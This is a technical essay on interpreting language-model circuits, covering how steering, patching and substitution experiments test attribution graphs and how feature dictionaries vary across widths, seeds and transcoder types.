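Fixing the MLP outputs within a range of layers prevents them from responding to the intervention. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, changing a layer-1 feature can alter the activation of a layer-3 feature, but the MLP outputs up to layer 5 are already fixed, so most or all of the knock-on effect disappears. A range that ended at the last layer would fix every MLP output in the model and leave nothing to test. A short range omits some of what the feature writes, so no single range measures the feature's whole effect.

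Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so the layer-3 feature changes and affects later features. This captures the indirect effects, but it computes them with the dictionary instead of the model's own MLPs, and the repeated encoding and decoding accumulates errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges.

Changing where the steering range ends can show roughly which layers contain the groups of features that pass a signal on. In the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through groups in layers 13 and beyond, which promote an A in second place, then "DA", then "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of steering an "Analytics" feature to level off before the range reached layer 13 and to shrink after that, because a longer range also fixes the outputs of those groups. In their other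 acronym experiments, they picked the range with the largest effect on the answer for each group, so those published effects are best cases.

### Which results are almost automatic

An edge's weight comes from a multiplication, and an intervention repeats that multiplication if it holds attention fixed, as the graph does, and covers the layers up to the target. If F has an edge of 0.8 to G and a researcher flips F's sign, G's pre-activation has to fall by 1.6. Ameisen and colleagues call such confirmations "nearly forced", and guaranteed if the intervention's range of layers ends where the target reads. Similarly, if the graph has no direct edge from F to G, the intervention is expected to show no direct effect.

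Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Inhibiting A will lower B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. That happens only if the model's own MLPs behave as the dictionary predicts. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways this prediction can fail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect path may not exist in the model. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the dictionary encodes a disturbed activation.

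The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects is partly automatic and partly informative. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues zeroed each feature in the graph, patching from the layer where it reads to two layers later. They measured the change in later features as a fraction of their original activation, and compared the absolute size of that change with the influence score over all paths. Few pairs of features had a high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

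A target one layer away responds to a direct edge almost automatically, so predicting the effect on a target ten layers away is a better test of the model. A single number covering both doesn't show how well graphs predict distant effects. Because it uses absolute values, it also doesn't measure whether the predicted sign is right. An amplification chain would score as well as a sequence of steps, because a strong dependence is enough for a high score.

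Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This result is less likely to hold by construction, since much of the influence has to pass through other features.

### How strongly to steer

If a group of features contributes c to some target, multiplying their activations by m changes the contribution by (m − 1)c. Setting them to zero removes c, a factor of −1 removes 2c, and a factor of −5 removes 6c. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to zero was too weak to change the model's answer, so they used negative factors instead. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

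The right steering factor depends on how much of the signal lies outside the grouped features, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Suppose the Texas signal has strength 1.0, with 0.5 in the grouped features and the rest in error nodes or ungrouped features. Zeroing the group leaves 0.5, and multiplying the group by −1 cancels the signal exactly. If the group held the whole signal, multiplying it by −1 would reverse the signal to −1.0, a state the model may never encounter.

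In the acronym experiments, some features had to be inhibited more strongly than others to have an effect. At a strength of −1, inhibiting the features for each word weakened the group that promotes its initial, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for "DA". But inhibiting the group for "DA", or the group for an A in second place, hardly changed the answer. The group for the A has only one feature and affects the answer mainly through the "DA" group, but inhibiting it at −5 did have an effect.

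The weak result at −1 was therefore not evidence that the group has no effect. The result at −5 isn't strong confirmation either, because the change is three times as large and feature activations are never negative in normal use. A control using random features would help. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran one on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and found that zeroing random features occasionally harmed performance, while multiplying them never improved it. A large enough disturbance can make an answer wrong in many ways, so an intervention that produces a particular correct answer is more convincing than one that only makes a correct answer wrong.

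### Michael Jordan: two paths to one answer

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. The graph shows one path to this answer from the words about sport and another from the name. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited each group of features in turn. Each inhibition had a large effect on "basketball" and a much smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two paths carry parallel evidence. If the name features had depended on the sport features, inhibiting the sport features would have lowered the name features too.

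*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of attention heads, supports the same reading without using a dictionary. In prompts of this form, it found "subject heads", which attend to the person's name and extract facts about that person even when the question doesn't ask for them. "Relation heads" attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports. Suppose the name adds 1 to "basketball" and 1 to "Chicago", and the relation adds 1 to "basketball" and 1 to "tennis". Only "basketball" reaches 2, although neither source alone ranks it first.

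The path from the name also passes through features for discussions of basketball, and inhibiting them also had a large effect on the answer. That part of the graph is in series and could contain a step from the player to the sport.

### Cutting the link between two features

The paper describing the cross-layer transcoder for the small Boolean network also proposes a test for features in series. The test ablates the interaction between two layers rather than a feature. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only strengthens what the earlier one wrote, and fail if the later layer needs the earlier result to compute something new.

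To cut the link from F to G, a researcher subtracts F's contribution from what G reads and leaves it in the residual stream for everything else. In the tiny amplification chain, target T receives 1.0 directly from F and 0.5 from G. The cut silences G, so T's input falls from 1.5 to 1.0. In the tiny sequence of steps, T's whole input of 1.0 comes from G, so it falls to 0. Whether T still fires also depends on its threshold:

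| Network | T's threshold | Input before the cut | Input after the cut | Does T still fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification chain | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Amplification chain | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Sequence of steps | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Sequence of steps with a shortcut | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes |

At a threshold of 1.2, the amplification chain fails just as a real step does, so a failure doesn't prove that G computes anything new. This could easily happen in a real model, where later layers have to keep strengthening a signal as the residual stream grows. Survival doesn't rule out a real step either, since in the last row G writes a new variable that T reads, but F's direct contribution is enough to keep T firing.

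Scaling up F's direct write to T from 1.0 to 1.5 after the cut can separate some of these cases. This restores the amplification chain at either threshold, but it doesn't restore the sequence of steps, because T doesn't read the direction F writes. It also has no effect if G only relays the same variable along a new direction, so that relay looks like a step. With the shortcut, the extra signal brings T's total back to 1.5 even though the new variable is still missing.

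### A published relative: planning the next word

In a similar experiment on language models, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen-3 (14B) usually gets this right. Its graph shows features for "accountant" that are active before the article and feed into features that promote "a" or "an".

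The researchers zeroed these planning features where a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing reduced the probability of the correct article and multiplying increased it, but almost only when the correct article was "an", the rarer one. They then repeated both changes with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing now reduced the probability of the correct article by less, and multiplying lowered it as often as it raised it.

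Much of the planning features' influence must therefore pass through later features. This alone doesn't show that there is a separate step, since an amplification chain of "accountant" features would also lose most of its effect if its later members were frozen. The content of the features is better evidence of a step. Steering the planning features often made the models write the planned noun but seldom "a" or "an", so the noun and the article behave like different variables.

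Poems allow a similar distinction. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku ends the next line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" on the line break, before the second line begins. When they suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The final word comes several words after the line break, so this effect was not guaranteed.

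If a model stores a planned word and uses it only at the end of the line, the word is still one variable. It becomes part of a step if the model also uses it to choose the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen credit the Claude experiments with showing this second use. They found that Qwen-3 models, even the large ones, often identified a rhyme in advance when writing couplets but seldom used it to choose the earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined.

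### Substituting one value for another

Unlike these other tests, substitution can directly test which variable a node carries, if the two values differ in one variable and agree in the other. For example, Dallas and Houston are different cities in the same state, so a node that carries "the state is Texas" should be interchangeable between a prompt about Dallas and one about Houston, while a copy of the city should not. This works because the relation from city to state is many-to-one.

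To run the test, a researcher records the node's activation on the Houston prompt and inserts it into the run on the Dallas prompt. For comparison, the researcher does the same with Oakland, which differs in both city and state. The question at the end of the prompt has to be chosen carefully. If it asks for the state's capital, the answer after inserting the Houston value is "Austin" whether the node carries the city or the state. A second question, about something that depends on the city, separates the two:

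| What the node carries | Capital question, Houston value | Capital question, Oakland value | Mayor question, Houston value |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Austin | Sacramento | Mayor of Houston |
| State | Austin | Sacramento | Mayor of Dallas |

The table assumes that the node controls the answer and that no other path interferes. For the mayor question, the researcher can check this by replacing everything the model represents at the word "Dallas" with its Houston counterpart. If the answer still doesn't change, the researcher can't use this question to find out what the node carries.

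Because of feature splitting, a dictionary may use different Texas features for Dallas and Houston, so it is safer to exchange the whole group than a single feature. Activations also vary with a prompt's wording, and inserting values from a reworded Dallas prompt shows how much change to expect from wording alone. If those values change later features by 5 per cent, values from a Houston prompt by 6 per cent, and values from an Oakland prompt by 60 per cent, the group behaves like a representation of the state. If the Houston values instead changed them by 55 per cent, it would behave like a representation of the city.

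To tell whether the group represents "the state is Texas" or "the capital is Austin", the researcher has to change the question instead of the city. Inserting California into a question about the governor of the state containing Dallas should change the answer if the group represents the state, but not if it represents only the capital.

The same design works for the other examples. Replacing "accountant" with "engineer" should leave "an" in place, and replacing it with "doctor" should give "a". Replacing Michael Jordan with another basketball player provides the same contrast as replacing Dallas with Houston.

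### What the published swaps show about Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Inhibiting the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas group and the group that promotes "Austin", left the group for saying a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" reduced the activity of the group for saying a capital but not that of the Texas group. Inhibiting the group for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

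Lindsey and colleagues then collected California features from the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, but those that weren't US states needed stronger injections. The researchers suggest these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, got similar results by steering a smaller model, Gemma 2 (2B), on the same question. Suppressing the Texas group gave "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the capital group gave "Texas". Adding a California feature gave "Sacramento". Lin calls the two suppressions strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

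Patel and colleagues tested more cases with milder changes. In their 100 questions about capitals, zeroing the supernode for the intermediate state or country lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the supernode raised it, whether or not the model had initially been right. The increase is more informative than the decrease because random damage rarely improves an answer.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* steers neurons directly in Llama 3.1 (8B), without a feature dictionary. The researchers picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups. They then steered each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions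 tested.

Steering one group, the six neurons for the word "state", didn't change the top answer. Perhaps "Dallas" and "capital" are enough to produce "Austin" without the word "state", but the six neurons may also have been too small a part of the mechanism.

How much these results prove depends on the alternative. Suppose the model recalls facts additively, as in the basketball example, and doesn't use Texas at all. "Dallas" promotes everything associated with Dallas, including Austin, "capital" promotes capitals, and Austin gets the highest total. Several of the published interventions would have turned out the same way:

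| Intervention | Two steps through Texas | Additive recall without Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Other capitals | Other capitals |
| Suppress capital | Not a capital | Not a capital |
| Suppress Texas | Other capitals | Austin |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento | Austin |

The last two rows are the evidence for a step from the state to its capital. The drop in Texas features after inhibiting Dallas is weak evidence for the step from the city to the state, because a direct edge nearly guarantees that drop. Comparing unmodified runs gives better evidence. When the prompt names Oakland instead of Dallas, California features replace the Texas ones, and no intervention could have forced that result.

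Together, these findings make a good case for a two-step path. They don't fully establish what the middle node represents, since a group of features that represented Oakland would also have led to "Sacramento". The text on which the features activate makes that unlikely, but none of these studies swapped the state features of two cities in the same state.

### The direct path from Dallas to Austin

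The graphs for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 (2B) contain a shortcut alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues describe the shortcut in Gemma as paths going straight from Dallas to Austin.

The top answer can hide such a shortcut. Suppose the Texas group adds 2 to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1, and that California features at normal strength add 2 to "Sacramento". (The numbers are invented.)

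| Change to the Texas group | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Set to zero, with California added | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the model outputs "Sacramento" although a third of the original support for "Austin" remains. Multiplying the Texas signal by −1 makes the shortcut even harder to detect, because the reversed signal outweighs it. If the shortcut contributed 3 to the score for "Austin", injecting California at normal strength would leave "Austin" ahead by 3 to 2, but a researcher who doubled the injection would still see "Sacramento". A swap is much more informative if the researcher also reports the smallest strength that works and the score left for the original answer.

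A model may change how much it relies on a shortcut rather than an intermediate step as it learns. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) decoded a model's intermediate layers at several stages of training, treating each layer as though it were the last. Early in training, the final answer became probable before the model had clearly represented the intermediate entity, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. Later in training, the intermediate entity emerged at layer 5 and the second step began at layer 6.

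*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues for a different account of two-step questions, in which the model recalls many related facts and attention in late layers extracts the one that answers the question. Its interventions suggest that direct recall matters more for weaker models and harder questions. A model may answer a two-step question correctly while failing one of the single steps, which is hard to explain unless it has a shortcut. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes that ordinary text is full of incidental cues, which make a robust shortcut hard to distinguish from real reasoning. For example, Dallas and Austin often appear in the same documents.

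The order of features across layers isn't enough to identify a real multi-step circuit. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) studied recall of single facts and simple word changes, such as plurals, in four model architectures. In the middle layers, information about the relation began to control the final position, but information about the particular entity did so only in late layers. A graph in which features for saying a capital precede features for "Austin" could simply reflect this order, which also appears in one-step questions.

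### Replacing the intermediate entity itself

The published experiment closest to a many-to-one substitution is in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi asked a model questions such as who is the head of state of a given person's country of citizenship, where the country is the intermediate entity, or "bridge". Shi ran the model on a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", recorded the residual stream at the country's name, and inserted it where the question describes the person's country.

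The neutral sentence mentions neither the person nor the question, so the inserted vector can't be a copy of the first entity. If the model still gives the right answer, it can take the second step from the country alone.

On 213 such questions, inserting a new bridge into Qwen2.5 (7B) produced the answer that matches the new bridge 68 per cent of the time. Without intervention, the model answered the original questions correctly 51 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 57 and 43 per cent for Llama 3 (8B), and 58 and 45 per cent for Qwen3 (8B).

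Shi also tested models that had learned a new fact by fine-tuning, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship. These models can state the new fact but usually fail to use it in a two-step question. In Qwen2.5, inserting the new bridge raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Inserting the old bridge or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent in any of the three models, so the effect depends on the content of the inserted vector, not merely on disturbing the model.

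Whether a substitution works also depends on the layer. In a separate test on the original Qwen2.5, insertion worked between layers 2 and 10 but failed in late layers, by which time the second step had started without the bridge. A substitution that fails at a late layer is therefore poor evidence against a step.

These results are strong evidence that models can take a second step from a representation of the intermediate entity. They are less informative about attribution graphs, because Shi replaced the whole residual stream at one position rather than particular features. This also overwrites any information about the person at that position, which could weaken a shortcut too. The models answered only about half of the original questions correctly, so the two-step path is far from reliable even where it exists.

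*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) changed one or two links of a chain of concepts in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In 40 cases, the model saw a national flag and answered a question about that country's capital. Changing only the components related to the first concept could redirect the final answer, and also changing those for the intermediate concept gave better control. The first result is consistent with either a multi-step circuit or a shortcut that skips the intermediate concept, because both begin at the first concept. The improvement suggests that the intermediate concept has some influence not fully determined by the first.

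### The missing experiment

For Dallas, the published swap changes the state and leaves the city alone. The published work does not include the reverse experiment, which would change the city while holding the state group at its Texas values. Combined with the exchange between Dallas and Houston, that experiment would measure both the step through the state and the shortcut around it in the same circuit.

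| City in the prompt | State features taken from | Question | If only the state group matters | If only the shortcut matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland prompt | Capital | Sacramento | Austin |
| Oakland | Dallas prompt | Capital | Austin | Sacramento |
| Dallas | Houston prompt | Capital | Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | Houston prompt | Mayor | Mayor of Dallas | Mayor of Dallas |

Lindsey and colleagues ran the experiment in the first row. In the second row, any support for "Sacramento" has to bypass the state group. If that support were a third of the usual score, about a third of the answer's support would come from the shortcut or from Californian features that the researcher left out of the group. To tell these apart, the researcher could exchange the residual stream at the relevant position, as Shi did, and see whether the remaining support shrinks.

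The two Houston rows apply the many-to-one test to the state group. If the last row gave the mayor of Houston instead, the group would also encode the city, and at least some of its nodes would be copies of the first variable rather than a step beyond it.

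## Whether the structure survives a change of dictionary

A researcher can also keep the model and the prompt and change only the dictionary. If six Copenhagen nodes then become one, nothing in the model has changed, which suggests that the six were never a fact about it. Written out, this argument has three premises:

1. The model's weights and the prompt determine what the model computes.
2. A fact about that computation stays the same when only the dictionary changes.
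3. The number of nodes for a variable does not stay the same.

It follows that the number of nodes isn't a fact about the model. The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on how much node counts vary.

Even if the graphs vary a lot between dictionaries, the model may still use a definite number of steps, because one dictionary could have missed a step. And if Texas comes between Dallas and Austin in the graph from every dictionary, the order is stable even if the number of Texas nodes isn't.

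### Width

A wider dictionary can add nodes to a graph or remove them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight sparse autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added feature that lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error supplies missing information, while one that raises the error duplicates information the dictionary already represents.

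Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its writing direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the closest one in the smallest dictionary. In a graph built with the smallest dictionary, that information would be in the error nodes.

A wider dictionary can also combine variables. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them once the dictionary is wide enough. In a graph, a single "blue square" node would then replace the parallel "blue" and "square" nodes.

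Leask and colleagues looked for features in a large dictionary that combine broader ones by training a small dictionary on the large one's writing directions. The small dictionary split an "Einstein" feature into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Across all the writing directions, the components explained only 55 per cent of the variance, so the large dictionary's features may not just be mixtures of broader ones.

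### Random seed

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different dictionary even with the same data and settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30 per cent of features recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 (8B).

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if any writing direction in that run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent of them. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capitalisation or punctuation. Removing them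 did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable features were active less often.

Across seeds, the unstable features together covered nearly the same subspace, but each run divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 directions were unrestricted and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. For such features, the group is a more reliable unit of analysis than any single feature.

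The picture is less stable for the transcoders behind attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 (4B), changing only the seed, and required both the reading and the writing directions to match:

| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Of these, neuron features | Share of activations from features found with both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
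| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

The widest dictionary has about thirty times as many features as the narrowest, but only slightly more than twice as many stable ones. About six in seven of the widest dictionary's activations come from features with no close counterpart in the dictionary trained with the other seed.

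### Replacing one ablation with another

Features that write in the same direction can fire in different places, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares the effects of removing them in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It measures how the model's output changes when a feature is removed, then repeats this with the feature's closest match from another seed. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

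The study also tests for splitting. If the second dictionary has divided the feature into pieces, removing all the pieces together should reproduce the original effect. It therefore tries a group of up to eight features, chosen one at a time so that their combined contribution comes as close as possible to the original feature's. A more flexible version fits a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary. Each setting has 2,560 pairs:

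| Setting | Single match passes | Up to eight features pass | Weighted sum passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Allowing eight features per match instead of one added at most five passing pairs. For features whose single match was poor, even the weighted sum passed at most 11 times in any setting. When the matches were shuffled among the features as a control, none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

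Features from one seed don't usually correspond to a few pieces in another, so clean splitting can't be the main reason ablations fail to carry over in these models. But both dictionaries in each comparison have the same width, and splitting mostly appears as dictionaries grow, so the result doesn't show that splitting is rare between a narrow dictionary and a wide one. Nobody has published the same test for language models.

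A short formula explains most of the failures. Let c be the cosine of the two writing directions, ρ the cosine of the two features' activations over all image positions, and r the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, as a share of the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

When r is 1 and c is 0.95, the difference is 0.195 if ρ is 0.95 and 0.67 if ρ is 0.7. Predicting a pass whenever this value is at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A cosine of 0.7 between directions, the usual standard for a match, is too lenient for claims about function.

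Li translated whole attribution graphs between dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M with different random seeds. Writing each direction as a combination of several from the other dictionary reproduced 57 per cent of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, compared with 22 per cent when features were paired one to one.

For the edges between features active in the first dictionary, combinations that could use every feature in the second dictionary reproduced 85 per cent, but those limited to its active features reproduced only 47 per cent. Most of the loss came from excluding features just below the activation cutoff. Restoring the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth.

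The two studies are compatible if dictionaries trained from different seeds have fairly similar feature directions but differ in when each feature fires. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so graphs from two seeds can differ more than the dictionaries' weights do.

### Per-layer or cross-layer: the MIT licence

Changing the type of transcoder can change the explanation as well as the number of nodes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues compare two graphs for the MIT licence, an open-source software licence that Gemma 2 (2B) has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

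The graph from per-layer transcoders has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". "Sell" is the only word that both groups promote.

The present-tense features receive direct input from the verbs in the list and from some features for software and legal text. The sale-word features depend on a larger circuit that detects the "and/or" construction and, separately, the licence context. They also receive direct input from words specific to the MIT licence, which may be the memorised part.

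To test whether the present-tense features respond only to this licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Multiplying their activations by −0.7 on the real licence changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". They then wrote a fictional licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active, and steering them moved the prediction towards words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

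They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. It does have a feature that promotes "sell" and related words, and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list. But both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, and those features either identify individual words or fire on nearly everything.

The graphs therefore suggest two different mechanisms. In the per-layer account, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text. In the cross-layer account, it looks up the next word from the words of the licence, without using general grammar. The two accounts predict different behaviour on a slightly altered licence, so the choice of dictionary affects more than the graph's appearance.

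Lange and colleagues argue that a cross-layer transcoder could reasonably absorb the present-tense features into a feature for the MIT licence if they fired only on that licence. Since the present-tense features also work on other text, they should have their own node. This is good evidence that the cross-layer graph lacks something the model can use.

Reversing the features is weaker evidence for the whole per-layer account. The features promote present-tense verbs, so reversing them should favour other forms almost automatically, even if the model could retrieve "sell" from memory without them. A better test would set them to zero on the real licence and measure how much of the support for "sell" remains. If the two graphs use the public transcoders from the researchers' other Gemma comparisons, the dictionaries come from separate projects and may differ in more than type.

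### Plain neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so the researcher has no dictionary width or seed to choose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that in Llama 3.1 (8B), about 200 MLP neurons were enough to account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. To test this, the researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. Researchers had long avoided neurons partly because circuits made of them seemed far too large.

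Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size as circuits made of MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap.

In the neuron version of the Dallas circuit, some variables also recur in several layers. The six neurons in the group for the word "capital" are in layers 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 and 20, and the two Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21. A learned dictionary can't have caused this repetition. The neurons in a group may still carry slightly different variables. For example, the layer-19 "capital" neuron responds to Washington, D.C.

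On another task, neurons gave a simpler description than transcoder features. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder trained on the same model also has features that promote large numbers, but some depend little on the starting year. Others apply to a narrow range, such as starting years from 06 to 14, and one affects the output only when the starting year is 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. But Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

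Neurons and transcoder features also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features make up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders they tested. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features.

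The evidence is mixed for the features that don't match a neuron. When Gemma 3 (4B) translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each respond to several concepts. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons into a clean "red" feature. The model fixes the number of neurons, but that number isn't a count of variables either.

### Is there one correct set of features?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that no single dictionary width gives such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. How to group features also depends on the task, as with the three "Digital" features. On this view, dictionaries will keep disagreeing however well researchers train them.

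Alternatively, narrow features may often mark real differences in function, in which case a coarse dictionary hides part of the mechanism. If so, two narrow features should recur across seeds, and exchanging them should change what the model does on some prompt. Stable features partly fit this prediction, since many of them respond to specific words or phrases, while most unstable ones don't. The transcoder features for two-word phrases are unresolved, because Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself represents those phrases.

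Other researchers blame the training objective and expect a better one to recover one feature per concept. If they are right, better objectives should make dictionaries trained from different seeds agree more without reconstructing activations less accurately. Some evidence supports this. In the GPT-2 experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues found that JumpReLU and Top-k dictionaries could both explain 90 per cent of the variance in activations, but 3.8 per cent of JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 11.8 per cent of Top-k features. They also pooled features from many runs, kept the most stable ones and trained briefly again. This produced a dictionary that was more stable than a normal one and reconstructed activations almost as well. Longer training alone helped less, and about 8 per cent of Top-k features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

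A better objective seems unlikely to identify one correct set of directions for every kind of concept. If a variable takes a continuous range of values in a plane, many sets of directions cover it equally well, so the choice among them is a convention. Texas is a more promising case for a single feature, because a city is either in the state or not.

### Agreement can come from a shared bias

Dictionaries trained with similar objectives can make the same mistake, so a node that appears in every dictionary may not be real, though people often assume it must be. For example, the training objective favors letting a Dallas feature absorb the Texas signal, whatever the seed. Several cross-layer transcoders could likewise learn the same shortcut, as the one for the small Boolean network suggests.

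A more stable dictionary can also be less accurate. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81 per cent of features were stable in a dictionary with a penalty on the sum of activations, far more than in the Top-k version, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for Top-k.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on where its training starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski normally start from random reading directions, and 11 per cent of the trained features then read in a direction at least loosely similar to a neuron's. When they started from the neurons' own reading directions, with the same data and model, the figure was 92 per cent, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries that start in the same way may therefore agree partly because of that shared choice.

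Gerasimov and colleagues ran a control that limits this objection. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights, and almost all the stable features disappeared, although automatic interpretability scores could still be high. Stable features therefore depend on something the model has learned and not on the training objective alone, even if the objective affects how the dictionary divides what was learned.

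Agreement between a dictionary and the neurons is stronger evidence than agreement between dictionaries trained from two seeds, because a dictionary's sparsity penalty did not shape the neurons. The Dallas circuit seems to pass this test, but people picked its neurons by hand when they already knew the groups from the earlier transcoder graph. Automatic grouping produced a "Dallas Texas" cluster and left the boundary between the first two steps unclear.
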